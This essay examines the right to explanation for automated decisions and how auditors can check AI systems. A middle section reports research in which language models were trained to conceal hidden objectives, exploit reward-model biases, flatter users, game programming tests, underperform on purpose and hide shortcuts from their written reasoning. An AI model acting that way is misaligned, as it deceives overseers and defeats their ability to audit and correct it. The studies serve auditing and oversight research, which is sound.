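If a competent person checked every refusal against the original records, a wrongly refused applicant might not need an explanation, because she would get the loan without knowing that anything had gone wrong. But checking every case is expensive, and the applicant often knows things that a reviewer doesn't, such as that she made the payment on time at another branch. If the lender reviews refusals only when applicants appeal, applicants need some basis for deciding whether to appeal. Vredenburgh likewise argues that people need both an appeals process to get a decision overturned and an explanation to know whether to use it.

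Contesting a decision may also be valuable for its own sake. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a study of AI that assists judges, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) distinguish the role of contesting a decision in correcting errors from its role in respecting people's dignity. If respect matters as well as correcting errors, fixing an error without hearing the applicant is worse than a successful appeal, even though both fix the error.

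Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, develops the objection that some explanations are impossible to get. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. She might reasonably ask why that matters. A long history could be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it could be more common among the rich, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. Taylor compares asking an automated system for such a reason to asking a cloud why it rained on you. He would evaluate these systems by their outcomes instead.

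But people chose to use loan history, or chose to let a model use it, and we can ask them why. Taylor concedes that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but objects that companies often keep those reasons secret. A law could require companies to disclose them. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, adds that people usually explain human decisions in everyday psychological terms, and that an explanation with a similar structure will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified. In some cases, a neural network will still rely on a pattern that nobody can make sense of. The lender could then explain why it trusts the network in general, but not why a particular fact counted against this applicant. For Vredenburgh, that could be a reason to forbid the network.

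The strength of the argument from rarity depends on cost. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, and in 1% of these cases only the applicant could spot the mistake. The lender doesn't know who those 1,000 people are, so it has to send everyone an explanation. If each letter costs €1, it spends €100 for every person who might get a wrong decision reversed, which seems reasonable. Hiring an adviser for every applicant might cost too much. So Karlan and Kugelberg's objection is much stronger against expensive forms of the right than against cheap ones.

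Karlan and Kugelberg also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of decisions in similar areas of science policy. This objection doesn't apply to Vredenburgh's argument, which also covers human bureaucracies, or to US credit law, which requires reasons for a refusal whether or not an algorithm made the decision. But a broad right would be disruptive if Taylor is correct that taking the case for explanations seriously would mean overhauling banking, medicine, education and policing, among other fields.

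### Decisions without fixed criteria

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz question whether informed self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation by itself. An explanation that helps people argue their case has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. In an open-ended decision, nobody can fix the criteria for a good choice in advance, so decision-makers have to discover them. They argue that in such decisions, reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy for people and, in a similar way, for AI systems, so a duty to give full explanations would make the decisions worse.

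An experienced scientist choosing the head of a new research group may recognise an unusual candidate's promise without being able to name a criterion that anyone else could check. If she had to defend her choice with checkable criteria, she might settle for the candidate with the most publications.

This objection seems right about some appointments, but it doesn't obviously apply to loans. A lender knows it is looking for people who will repay, and Rudin's results with criminal records suggest that simple models can be about as accurate as opaque ones on tabular data like a lender's. Many decisions about taxes and welfare benefits are also supposed to follow rules that officials set in advance. The objection therefore limits the right most in areas like hiring, where an applicant might be entitled only to know that the employer used no forbidden criterion.

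Even where explanations reduce accuracy, they may leave fewer errors in the end if enough people use them to get wrong decisions reversed. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 800 people and an explainable one wrongly refuses 1,000. If explanations enable 300 of the 1,000 to get their refusals reversed, 700 wrong refusals remain, which is fewer than with the opaque model. If only 100 succeed, 900 remain, which is more.

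Cordasco and Véliz allow that organisations sometimes owe people full explanations for reasons other than self-advocacy, namely legality, fairness and trust. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* adds another such reason, based on what decision-makers need.

### What people have done with explanations

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used an algorithm to automatically notify people that they owed money for welfare payments. The algorithm spread each person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half. The algorithm would calculate an income of A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights and might classify the picker as ineligible for benefits during the 13 fortnights without work. Public awareness campaigns told people about this method, and Vredenburgh reports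 that they were able to correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notices.

This supports the view that a general description of the rule can be enough to hold an institution to account. The description worked because people knew what they had earned each fortnight and could see where the assumption went wrong. But the loan applicant would need the lender's data about her as well as the points rule, because she wouldn't otherwise know that the lender had a missed payment on file.

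The people in these cases rarely acted alone. The welfare recipients had campaigners, Behm had a friend with inside information and a father with legal training, and CK, the Austrian phone customer, had a court-appointed expert and still spent years in litigation. The students affected by the A-level algorithm protested together. These examples fit Vredenburgh's argument for free advocates better than the hope that a clear letter will be enough.

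Cases like these can't show how often explanations help, because someone who reads a letter and gives up leaves no record. A count of requests for explanations would be hard to interpret too, because people who don't ask may be satisfied or may not know that they can ask. A lender could learn more by sending different letters to randomly chosen groups of refused applicants. One group might get the nearest counterfactual, and another the rule and the facts on file. The lender could compare how many people in each group challenge the refusal, how many get an error corrected, and how many get a loan within two years. It would also have to check the records of people who didn't complain, to find the errors they missed.

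People's judgments about whether a decision seems fair can mislead, although asking for them would be quicker. Wachter and colleagues cite research by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which algorithms became less accurate and slightly more racially biased when they relied mainly on facts people considered fair to use. A person can find nothing objectionable in a list of inputs and fail to see that together they act as a stand-in for race. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to uncover such bias, but an applicant with a single letter cannot carry one out.

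## What auditors need from an explanation

Auditors can carry out that kind of analysis because they can look at thousands of decisions at once, and they usually have technical training and weeks to work, while an applicant has only a letter and perhaps an evening to study it. But the company that supplies an auditor's information may be fined if the audit goes badly, so it has more reason to mislead an auditor than an applicant.

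### Two groups of a hundred

Suppose a regulator asks the toy lender for the files of 200 applicants, 100 born abroad and 100 born in the country. Everyone has an income of €40,000 and one missed payment. They differ only in how long they have lived at their address.

| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| One year at the address (4 points, refused) | 80 | 20 |
| Two years at the address (7 points, approved) | 20 | 80 |
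| Refusals | 80 | 20 |

The lender could truthfully send all 100 refused applicants the same letter, telling them that they scored 4 points and that a second year would have been enough. An applicant could understand her letter fully and still not learn from it that the lender refuses four times as many people in one group as in the other. The lender's rule doesn't use birthplace, so a list of its inputs wouldn't show the difference either.

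The regulator finds the gap by counting, without any explanation, and can then use the rule to find where the gap comes from. In both groups, the lender refuses everyone with one year at their address and nobody with two, so the whole difference comes from time at address. The rule uses this time both to award points and to set the size of the penalty for a missed payment. If the lender deducted three points for a missed payment regardless of time at address, people with one year would score 6 and the lender would approve all 200. The gap among these people therefore depends on the two extra penalty points for recent movers, and the regulator can ask the lender for evidence that those points are justified.

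### What, why, how and where

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) sorts questions about an AI system using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. "What" questions are about which outputs the system gives for which inputs. "Why" questions are about which pattern in the world the system is tracking and whether that pattern is appropriate. "How" questions are about the steps inside the system, and "where" questions are about the hardware that carries them out. A clerk who types in loan applications mostly needs answers to "what" questions, while engineers need answers to "how" and "where" questions. Zednik thinks that applicants and auditors both mainly need answers to "why" questions.

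In a well-known but probably apocryphal story, a neural network was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It learned to recognise the weather instead, because all the photographs of friendly tanks came from a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks from a cloudy one. Asking why the network classified a tank as friendly could have revealed the problem, but more photographs from the same two days would not have.

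Zednik's grouping hides a difference between the applicant and the regulator that matters for explanation requirements. The applicant asks why the lender refused her, and the answer is in her file. The regulator asks why the lender refused 80 people in one group and 20 in the other, and the answer depends partly on the population, because more of the people born abroad had moved recently. Speith and colleagues separate the two roles in their hiring example for a similar reason.

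Whether an explanation is good can depend on who reads it. Martens and colleagues fault explanations that reveal a bank's secret income threshold or present a lay applicant with a SHAP chart. But a regulator with a duty of confidentiality needs the threshold, and its staff can learn to read the chart.

Zednik also says that people with "why" questions can look at the world without having to look inside the system. This works well for the points rule, but it is much less clear that it works for a large language model.

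### When the explainer has something to hide

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations by whether the people involved want the same thing. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want it to work. A bank and a customer who suspects it of discrimination have opposing interests, because the bank expects the customer to use the explanation against it. Bordt and colleagues think post-hoc explanations have many uses in the first kind of situation but are pointless or even harmful in the second.

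They assume that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true. But they argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only many possible summaries, each with its own assumptions. The company chooses the explanation method, its settings, and the comparison data. It also chooses the model from several that are about equally accurate. Since there is no correct explanation to compare the result with, an auditor can't show that the company chose wrongly. The company can therefore get a convenient explanation without doing anything an expert would call improper.

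In the German credit records, which contain 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found over 100 different counterfactual explanations to choose from for every individual. When they switched to another type of model, fewer than half of one typical person's counterfactuals still worked. A test on breast cancer data is more worrying, because SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same kind of model trained on random labels. An auditor who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second model had learned nothing useful.

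Companies can also deceive on purpose. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review, describes research in which post-hoc explanations made a discriminating model look fair. This can happen even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on the explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

Even true explanations can hide what a model relies on if the company selects them carefully. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual cherry-picked if the company's own ranking would have put a different one first. The auditor sees only the ranking the company says it used. The paper covers auditors who see only the explanations, part of the procedure that produced them, or all of it. Cherry-picking was very hard to detect in every case, because honestly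 chosen counterfactuals vary so much that cherry-picked ones don't stand out. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cheating afterwards.

I find this argument convincing for complicated models but not for simple ones. The points rule does have a correct explanation, and an auditor could expose a false one by adding up the points. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that tested this with an uncooperative company.

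Someone who explains a decision has more reason to be truthful if others can test the explanation and will ask for more later. A refused applicant may deal with the lender only once, but a regulator can return every year, check a sample of its refusal letters and fine the lender for false ones. So audits could make explanations more honest for applicants even if the auditors never rely on those explanations themselves.

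### How many questions an explanation saves

Bordt and colleagues go further and say that auditors should ignore a company's explanations. To check whether an explanation matches the model, an auditor must be able to submit files to the model and see its decisions. An auditor with that access can test the model for discrimination directly.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) partly answers this by calculating how much work explanations save an auditor. The auditor wants to know whether a hidden model is sensitive to some input, meaning that changing that input alone sometimes changes the decision. The auditor makes up files, and the company returns a decision and an explanation for each.

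Without explanations, an auditor can submit random pairs of files that differ only in the input being tested. If 1% of all such pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such difference.

With a counterfactual explanation, a single file can be enough. The model has to be a weighted sum with a pass mark, and the explanation has to give the nearest file, in straight-line distance, that gets the opposite decision. The shortest way to the pass mark changes every input in proportion to its weight. Suppose a simpler lender always deducts five points for a missed payment, so that its weights are 2 for each €10,000 of income, 1 for each year and -5 for each missed payment. The refused applicant needs one more point. The nearest approved file changes her income by 2/30 of €10,000, her time at the address by 1/30 of a year and her missed payments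 by -5/30:

2 × 2/30 + 1 × 1/30 + (-5) × (-5/30) = 30/30 = 1 point

The letter would tell her to earn €667 more, stay 12 days longer and have missed five-sixths of a payment. This is useless to her, but it gives an auditor the exact ratio of the three weights. If the file also included her birthplace and the nearest approved file left it unchanged, the auditor would know that the model did not use birthplace. With most other models and most other counterfactuals, the auditor couldn't draw that conclusion.

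The toy lender would pass this test for birthplace because its rule doesn't use birthplace, but it would still refuse 80 people in one group and 20 in the other. Sensitivity to an input and a difference between groups are separate problems, so an auditor has to test for both.

Other explanations reduce the number of questions an auditor must ask by less, or less reliably. An anchor describes a range of similar files that get the same decision. Yadav and colleagues proved that in the worst case anchors give an auditor no advantage over seeing the decisions alone, although typical anchors more than halved the number of questions on census data. For decision trees, the explanation was the path a file takes through the tree. On credit default data, auditors with these paths needed 17 to 54 files on average, depending on the tree's size, while random testing took 176 to 905.

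These savings depend on the company telling the truth. If it answers every question with a different model from the one it uses, no auditor can tell from the answers. If only the explanations might be false, the auditor has to check them, which can take more work than they save. To check an anchor's claimed accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, Yadav and colleagues' formula requires about 18,400 files, compared with 300 pairs for the test without explanations. They conclude that auditors who expect lies should not use anchors.

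Some auditors can't make up files. A consumer group, for instance, may have only the decisions and letters that people send it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies this situation and treats an explanation as a simple rule plus a region of similar people for whom the rule should hold. To check an explanation, the group needs the cases of other people in the same region. If one applicant in 1,000 falls in that region, 5,000 letters will include only about five people to check it against.

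Halving the size of the regions roughly doubles the number of letters needed, and the regions can be tiny. In an artificial example with *d* inputs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that an explanation in the form of a weighted sum either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or applies to a region containing at most 3^(1-*d*) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Real loan data needn't be this bad, and they accept that auditors can check some explanations of simple tables. But they conclude that for models with many inputs, groups of users can't check the explanations from decisions and letters alone, so somebody with more access has to do it.

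These results mostly support Bordt and colleagues, but explanations can still help an auditor decide what to test. Direct tests cover only what somebody thinks to check. A regulator will compare people by birthplace because discrimination law requires it, but it has no obvious reason to test whether the penalty for a missed payment changes after two years at an address. An explanation might suggest that test, even if the company wrote the explanation to make itself look good. The auditor can treat it like a tip from an interested party, which is worth following up but isn't evidence until somebody has checked it.

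### What more access adds

An auditor with query access could submit the refused applicant's file twice, with one year at the address and with two, and see the score rise from 4 to 7. But the lender might replace the model after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studied how far a company can exploit this, measuring the gap in approval rates between groups. Larger audit budgets reduced the room for manipulation but never removed it, so a company can get around statistical tests as well as explanations. Companies that started with a more biased model generally ended up with a larger gap.

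An auditor with a copy of the model has a partial remedy, which is to compare the copy's decisions with the lender's later on. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party who answers the auditor's questions, which would also protect trade secrets. An auditor who also had the training data could look for the source of a problem, such as too few people born abroad among past borrowers.

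Even full access doesn't produce a uniquely correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues imagine an auditor who can read the source code and retrain the model with different settings. The auditor could rule out some kinds of manipulation and run powerful tests, but couldn't easily show that the company should have chosen a different network, which would have given different explanations. The law gives some EU authorities a right to this kind of information. They will get more from it by running their own tests than by checking the company's account.

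### Looking for a hidden objective

The toy lender's model has three inputs, so a patient auditor could try nearly every realistic combination. A large language model accepts any text, and it might behave badly only in rare circumstances that no tester thinks of. Zednik's suggestion that auditors can leave the inside of a system to engineers is therefore hardest to defend for large language models.

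*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an exercise that Anthropic ran on this problem. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models had odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. It then acted on those biases, for instance by adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong, and learned to conceal its objective.

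Four teams that knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data all discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and failed. The successful teams used tricky prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

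The exercise is good evidence that access helps, but weaker evidence that auditors need to understand how a network works internally. The team that failed lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. Someone can find a training document about chocolate in recipes by reading plain English, without interpreting the network. Four teams and one model are also a small sample.

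*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, used AI investigators in place of human teams. It included 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess. One model flattered its users, one favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

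The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, and it didn't require looking inside the network.

Tools that looked inside the model gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they made the investigator slightly worse than conversation alone. One model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts by conversation, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with the best tools that did not look inside the model.

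Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right conclusion. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder's output pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. In both cases the investigator received the information without understanding it, as can also happen to applicants who read refusal letters.

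The results don't settle how useful interpretability is. A stronger investigator might have made better use of the same tools. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops on its own. They also mention an earlier exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which access from outside wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

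### What single neurons do

A sparse autoencoder is a trained model that only approximates the network's activity, so auditors who use one have to consider how faithful it is, as they would with any post-hoc explanation. Researchers turned to these tools because they generally believed that a network's neurons, its individual computing units, each represent several unrelated concepts. If most neurons each represented just one recognisable concept, auditors could interpret them directly.

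Some neurons have a role that people can recognise. Zednik describes a 2018 study in which Bau and colleagues examined networks that generate pictures of churches and their surroundings. They found neurons, or small groups of them, that responded to trees. They could remove or add trees by switching these neurons off or on, without making the pictures worse.

Zednik expects networks to spread many of their tasks over large numbers of neurons, which would leave an auditor no small group to read or switch off for such a task. A neuron in a language model might also respond to legal terms in one text and to cooking in another. An auditor could work with such a neuron, but would have to interpret it again for each text instead of looking it up in a fixed list.

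Audits would be easier if auditors could read most neurons directly, because they would rely on one less layer of approximation. But even if 95% of the neurons in a network of two million had one clear function, 100,000 would remain unclear, and a developer's worst problem could be among them. Auditors could also know what each neuron does without knowing what the neurons do together. The regulator could know that one part of the lender's system tracks addresses and another tracks missed payments without knowing that the penalty shrinks after two years, the interaction that produced the whole gap between the two groups. A list of neurons would be most useful for suggesting experiments. For example, an auditor could switch off the neurons that seem to track a person's origin and see whether the decisions change.

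### The reasoning a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like an ideal explanation because it is in ordinary language and the model produces it while working on the task. If the written steps were the ones that led to the answer, an auditor could read them instead of examining the model's neurons.

Auditors can't assume this, because training can change what a model says without changing what it does. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained models not to confess their hidden behaviour. Before this training, the models often admitted the behaviour when asked. Afterwards they admitted it far less often but still showed it. Those admissions were answers to questions, not written reasoning, but a developer might accidentally get a similar result with written reasoning. Models sometimes take shortcuts in training, getting a good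 grade without doing the task properly. If a developer penalised reasoning that mentioned a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them.

Suppose that a model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 of them. After such a penalty, it still takes 100 but mentions only 60. Someone who saw only the written reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model had become more honest. An auditor who knew that the model now left out 40% of its shortcuts could divide 60 by 0.6 to get the true count of 100. To learn that rate, someone has to set tasks with known shortcuts and check the model's actions as well as its written reasoning.

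The written reasoning is still useful, but more for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model writes that it is going to fake a test result, an auditor has very good reason to check what it did next, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the model did the work properly. An auditor should also ask the developer whether it has ever penalised the content of the model's reasoning, even by mistake, because clean-looking reasoning is weaker evidence if the model learned to produce it under a penalty.

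A lender that rewrites its refusal letters until people stop complaining creates a similar problem. In both cases, judging the explanation by how it looks makes it a worse guide to what happened.

### Tests that understanding helps to design

An auditor's verdict should rest on tests and statistics as far as possible, because other people can repeat them. The lender can dispute a regulator's interpretation of its model, but it can't easily dispute that it refused 80 people in one group and 20 in the other. An auditor who feels sure they understand a model may also be as wrong as Chromik's participants were about their loan predictions.

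Auditors' understanding is easier to test than applicants'. A tester can plant faults in a system, as Anthropic and Sheshadri et al. did, and see which auditors find them. A regulator could require outside evaluators to pass such a test before it relied on their reports. The planted faults would have to vary a lot, since the AuditBench results differed so much between kinds of models.

But an auditor who has only statistics may misread them when circumstances change. Suppose that 30 of the 80 people born in the country who had been at their address for two years move house and then apply. They now have zero years at their address and score 3 points, so the lender refuses 50 people in that group instead of 20. The gap between the groups falls from 60 percentage points to 30. A regulator that tracked only the gap might conclude that the lender had become fairer, although the rule is the same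 and 30 more people have been refused. If the regulator understood the rule, it would know to compare people with the same time at their address, and would see that nothing had improved.

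## Whether evidence of reliability can replace understanding

If testing can show auditors that a system works, perhaps nobody else needs to understand it. On this view, a lender owes its applicants a system that refuses the right people, and good evidence that it does. Understanding would be at most one way to get that evidence, and often a slow one. This view threatens the justifying claim, because the reason for the requirement would be reliability rather than the value of understanding.

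### Means and ends

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan advises pursuing fairness and similar goals directly. Krishnan argues that people who describe their problem as a lack of interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem itself and overlook others. Stefan Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* summarises Krishnan's answers for three purposes interpretability is supposed to serve.

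One purpose is to justify relying on a score. Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the theory that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people trust a thermometer this way without knowing how it works. Another purpose is to prevent discrimination. People can detect it from statistics about outcomes and reduce it with existing techniques, without explaining the model. The last purpose is to help people combine their own judgment with the system's. Krishnan suggests they only need to know which facts the system considered. An officer who knows that the bank caused a missed payment, and that the score counts missed payments, can tell that the score is too low.

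The answer about discrimination is convincing for detection. The regulator with 200 files only had to count to find the gap between people born abroad and people born in the country. Repairing the system is harder without knowing the rule. The lender could close the gap by lowering the pass mark from 5 to 4, but it would then also lend to someone with an income of €10,000, two years at her address and no missed payments, who scores 2 + 2 = 4. A regulator that knows the rule can focus directly on the two extra penalty points for recent movers. Krishnan could reply that the lender can try many repairs and keep the one with the best results. That would often work, so understanding saves effort here but isn't necessary.

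The answer about combining judgments is weaker. Buijsman points out that lists of important inputs have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They have also made mistakes by relying on good theories. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

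According to Buijsman, Alex John London concludes that, given the state of medical knowledge, it makes no sense to hold AI to a higher standard. Where people know little about causes, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a cancer. If an opaque program finds 95 of the cases and a readable one finds 90, a hospital that insists on the readable program misses five more cases.

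Critics of interpretability have called the preference for it a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This preference matters even if the only goal is to save lives, because doctors may not act on every correct warning from a system they can't interpret. If a black box gave 95 correct warnings and an interpretable system gave 90, doctors who acted on 80% of the black box's warnings and all of the interpretable system's would treat 76 people using the black box and 90 using the interpretable system.

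The comparison with medicines also implies a stricter standard of evidence than it seems to. Regulators approve a drug for a particular disease after trials that compare people who took it with people who didn't. Developers often test an AI system only by checking its predictions against old records, which provides much weaker evidence about what will happen when people use it.

A patient and her doctor usually want the same thing, and both accept decisions based on what happened to similar people. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, compares the COMPAS risk scores with an imaginary program that predicts cancer. Both use a person's postcode. Living in a certain area might raise the risk of arrest because of how the police work there, and the risk of cancer because of old industrial pollution. A patient would have no reason to object if a doctor offered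 her extra screening because of her postcode, but a prisoner refused parole because of his could fairly say that it doesn't matter what his neighbours do. Even if the two programs were equally accurate, accuracy would justify the decision better to the patient than to the prisoner, with a loan applicant somewhere in between.

### What makes a system reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the most detailed version of this view, computational reliabilism. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff have good grounds to believe its results if the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable.

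| Evidence | What it involves | What the toy lender might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with experimental data | The computer adds up the points correctly, and people with high scores repay more often |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether a result comes from the core of the model or from an accident of how someone built it | Small changes to the points reverse few decisions |
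| Past use | A record of earlier successes and failures | Other lenders have used the rule for years |
| Expert knowledge | The judgment of people who know the subject | Experienced loan officers think the rule counts the right things |

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't do this job. Suppose a program classifies a mole as cancerous, and a second program draws a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered to the result. Somebody has to trust the second program, which may be as opaque as the first. This is a good argument against post-hoc explanations that nobody has tested, but it doesn't apply to the points rule, because a reader can see the rule itself. Durán and Jongsma also don't fully reject transparency. They say their approach doesn't require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

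Reliability in their sense requires more than a high score on a test. *Beyond Transparency: Computational Reliabilism as an Externalist Epistemology of Algorithms* (Durán, 2026) discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its accuracy was about 95% on a collection of more than 1,850 photographs. When Wu and Zhang gave it random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable. As Buijsman explains, experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality, so high accuracy on the photographs does not make the network reliable.

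That verdict is surely right, but it depends on the experts understanding crime well enough to know what could and couldn't be a sign of it, even though they don't need to understand the network. So computational reliabilism replaces some of the need to understand the model with a need for people who understand its subject.

A reliable result also doesn't settle what to do. In another of Durán and Jongsma's examples, an algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Two doctors believe the warning, but one gives antibiotics immediately to guard against the infection, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability gives doctors good grounds for believing a result but doesn't by itself justify acting on it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people already adopt reliabilism about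 machine learning without saying so. A lender might likewise slide from believing a forecast to acting on it, though even a perfectly calibrated 12% risk of default doesn't determine whether to refuse the loan.

### The link between a model and the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else. One example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only a board and two kinds of coins. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the player moves it to the nearest empty square, and repeats this until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule allows a coin to stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

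People can learn from Schelling's model without knowing the order in which the coins moved, or whether he used coins or a computer. But for years nobody had evidence that real families move for the kind of reason the model assumes. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. Without such evidence, the model shows only how segregation could arise, not why any real city is segregated. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, rather than complexity or opacity, is the main obstacle to scientists understanding the world with neural networks.

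The toy lender example supports part of this argument. Anyone can read the lender's rule, but the rule doesn't show whether recent movers with a missed payment really default more often. So people may learn nothing about a subject from a transparent model of it, though it is less clear that they can learn much from an opaque one.

Sullivan's account does assume that researchers know roughly which features a network relies on, and Durán, citing Räz and Beisbart, takes it to depend partly on what is inside the model. The main objection is that this rough knowledge is not enough to understand why something happens. Sullivan compares a network to a program that calculates factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A climate scientist can use that program without knowing which of several methods it follows, but the scientist knows what the answer should be for every number. Nobody has a similar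 description of what a network does for every input, so people lack the function itself as well as the method of calculating it. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10^236 forms, and the standard collection of handwritten digits has labels for only 70,000 pictures. People may still learn from a network that certain records predict a disease, but that falls far short of understanding why people get the disease.

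Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misdescribed what is missing. A network trained on real data already has an empirical link to the world, but researchers usually don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns it finds, a gap Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. If a lender's network finds that recent movers default more, the records may support this beyond doubt without showing whether moving uses up people's savings or whether people with insecure jobs both move and default more often. Jensen would therefore treat such networks as models that describe a phenomenon well without explaining it.

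This debate is about understanding borrowers, diseases and cities. It matters less to the applicant, who wants to understand a decision. The lender could know exactly why recent movers default and still not have told her that it recorded a missed payment. The debate matters much more to an auditor or an expert who has to judge whether a system is fit for its task.

### The asthma rule

The best-known test of these ideas is the pneumonia case described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods of predicting which patients would die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate. But *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers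 the risk of death. The researchers decided that the networks weren't safe to use on patients and chose a simpler model.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors considered them to be in great danger, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. If the hospital had relied on the prediction that these patients were at low risk and sent them home, they would have lost the care that kept their death rate down.

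An accuracy test on past records would not have caught the problem. Suppose that 5% of the patients with asthma die with intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. One program predicts a risk of 5% for each of them, and another predicts 20%. A common measure of error takes the gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), squares it and averages the results over all patients. Since 5% of the patients in the records died, the two programs get these errors:

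Predicting 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

Predicting 20%: 0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.20² = 0.07

The program that knows what would happen at home looks worse. More records from the same hospital would give the same result.

A trial in which doctors followed the program's advice could have revealed the error only if more patients died, and it might have missed the error even then. Suppose the trial had 1,000 patients, 50 of them with asthma. Sending those 50 home would raise the expected number of deaths among them from 2.5 to 10. If about 95 of the other patients die either way, the total rises from roughly 98 to 105, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To notice the increase, the researchers would need a reason to count patients with asthma separately.

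A reliabilist can answer that nobody had tested the program for the right task. It predicted deaths under normal care very well, but the hospital wanted to know whom it could safely send home. A policy of using AI systems only for what tests had shown they could do would have kept this one away from patients. This answer is strong, but it requires somebody to notice that the two tasks are different. Sullivan reports that the original project assumed that patients with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A careful reader could have questioned this assumption without looking inside any model, but in fact the readable rule exposed the mistake.

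This took two kinds of understanding. People could see from the rule what one model had learned, and they knew enough medicine to recognize that it couldn't be safe to act on. Nobody had to understand the neural network. According to Sullivan, researchers inferred that it had probably learned the same thing from the same data.

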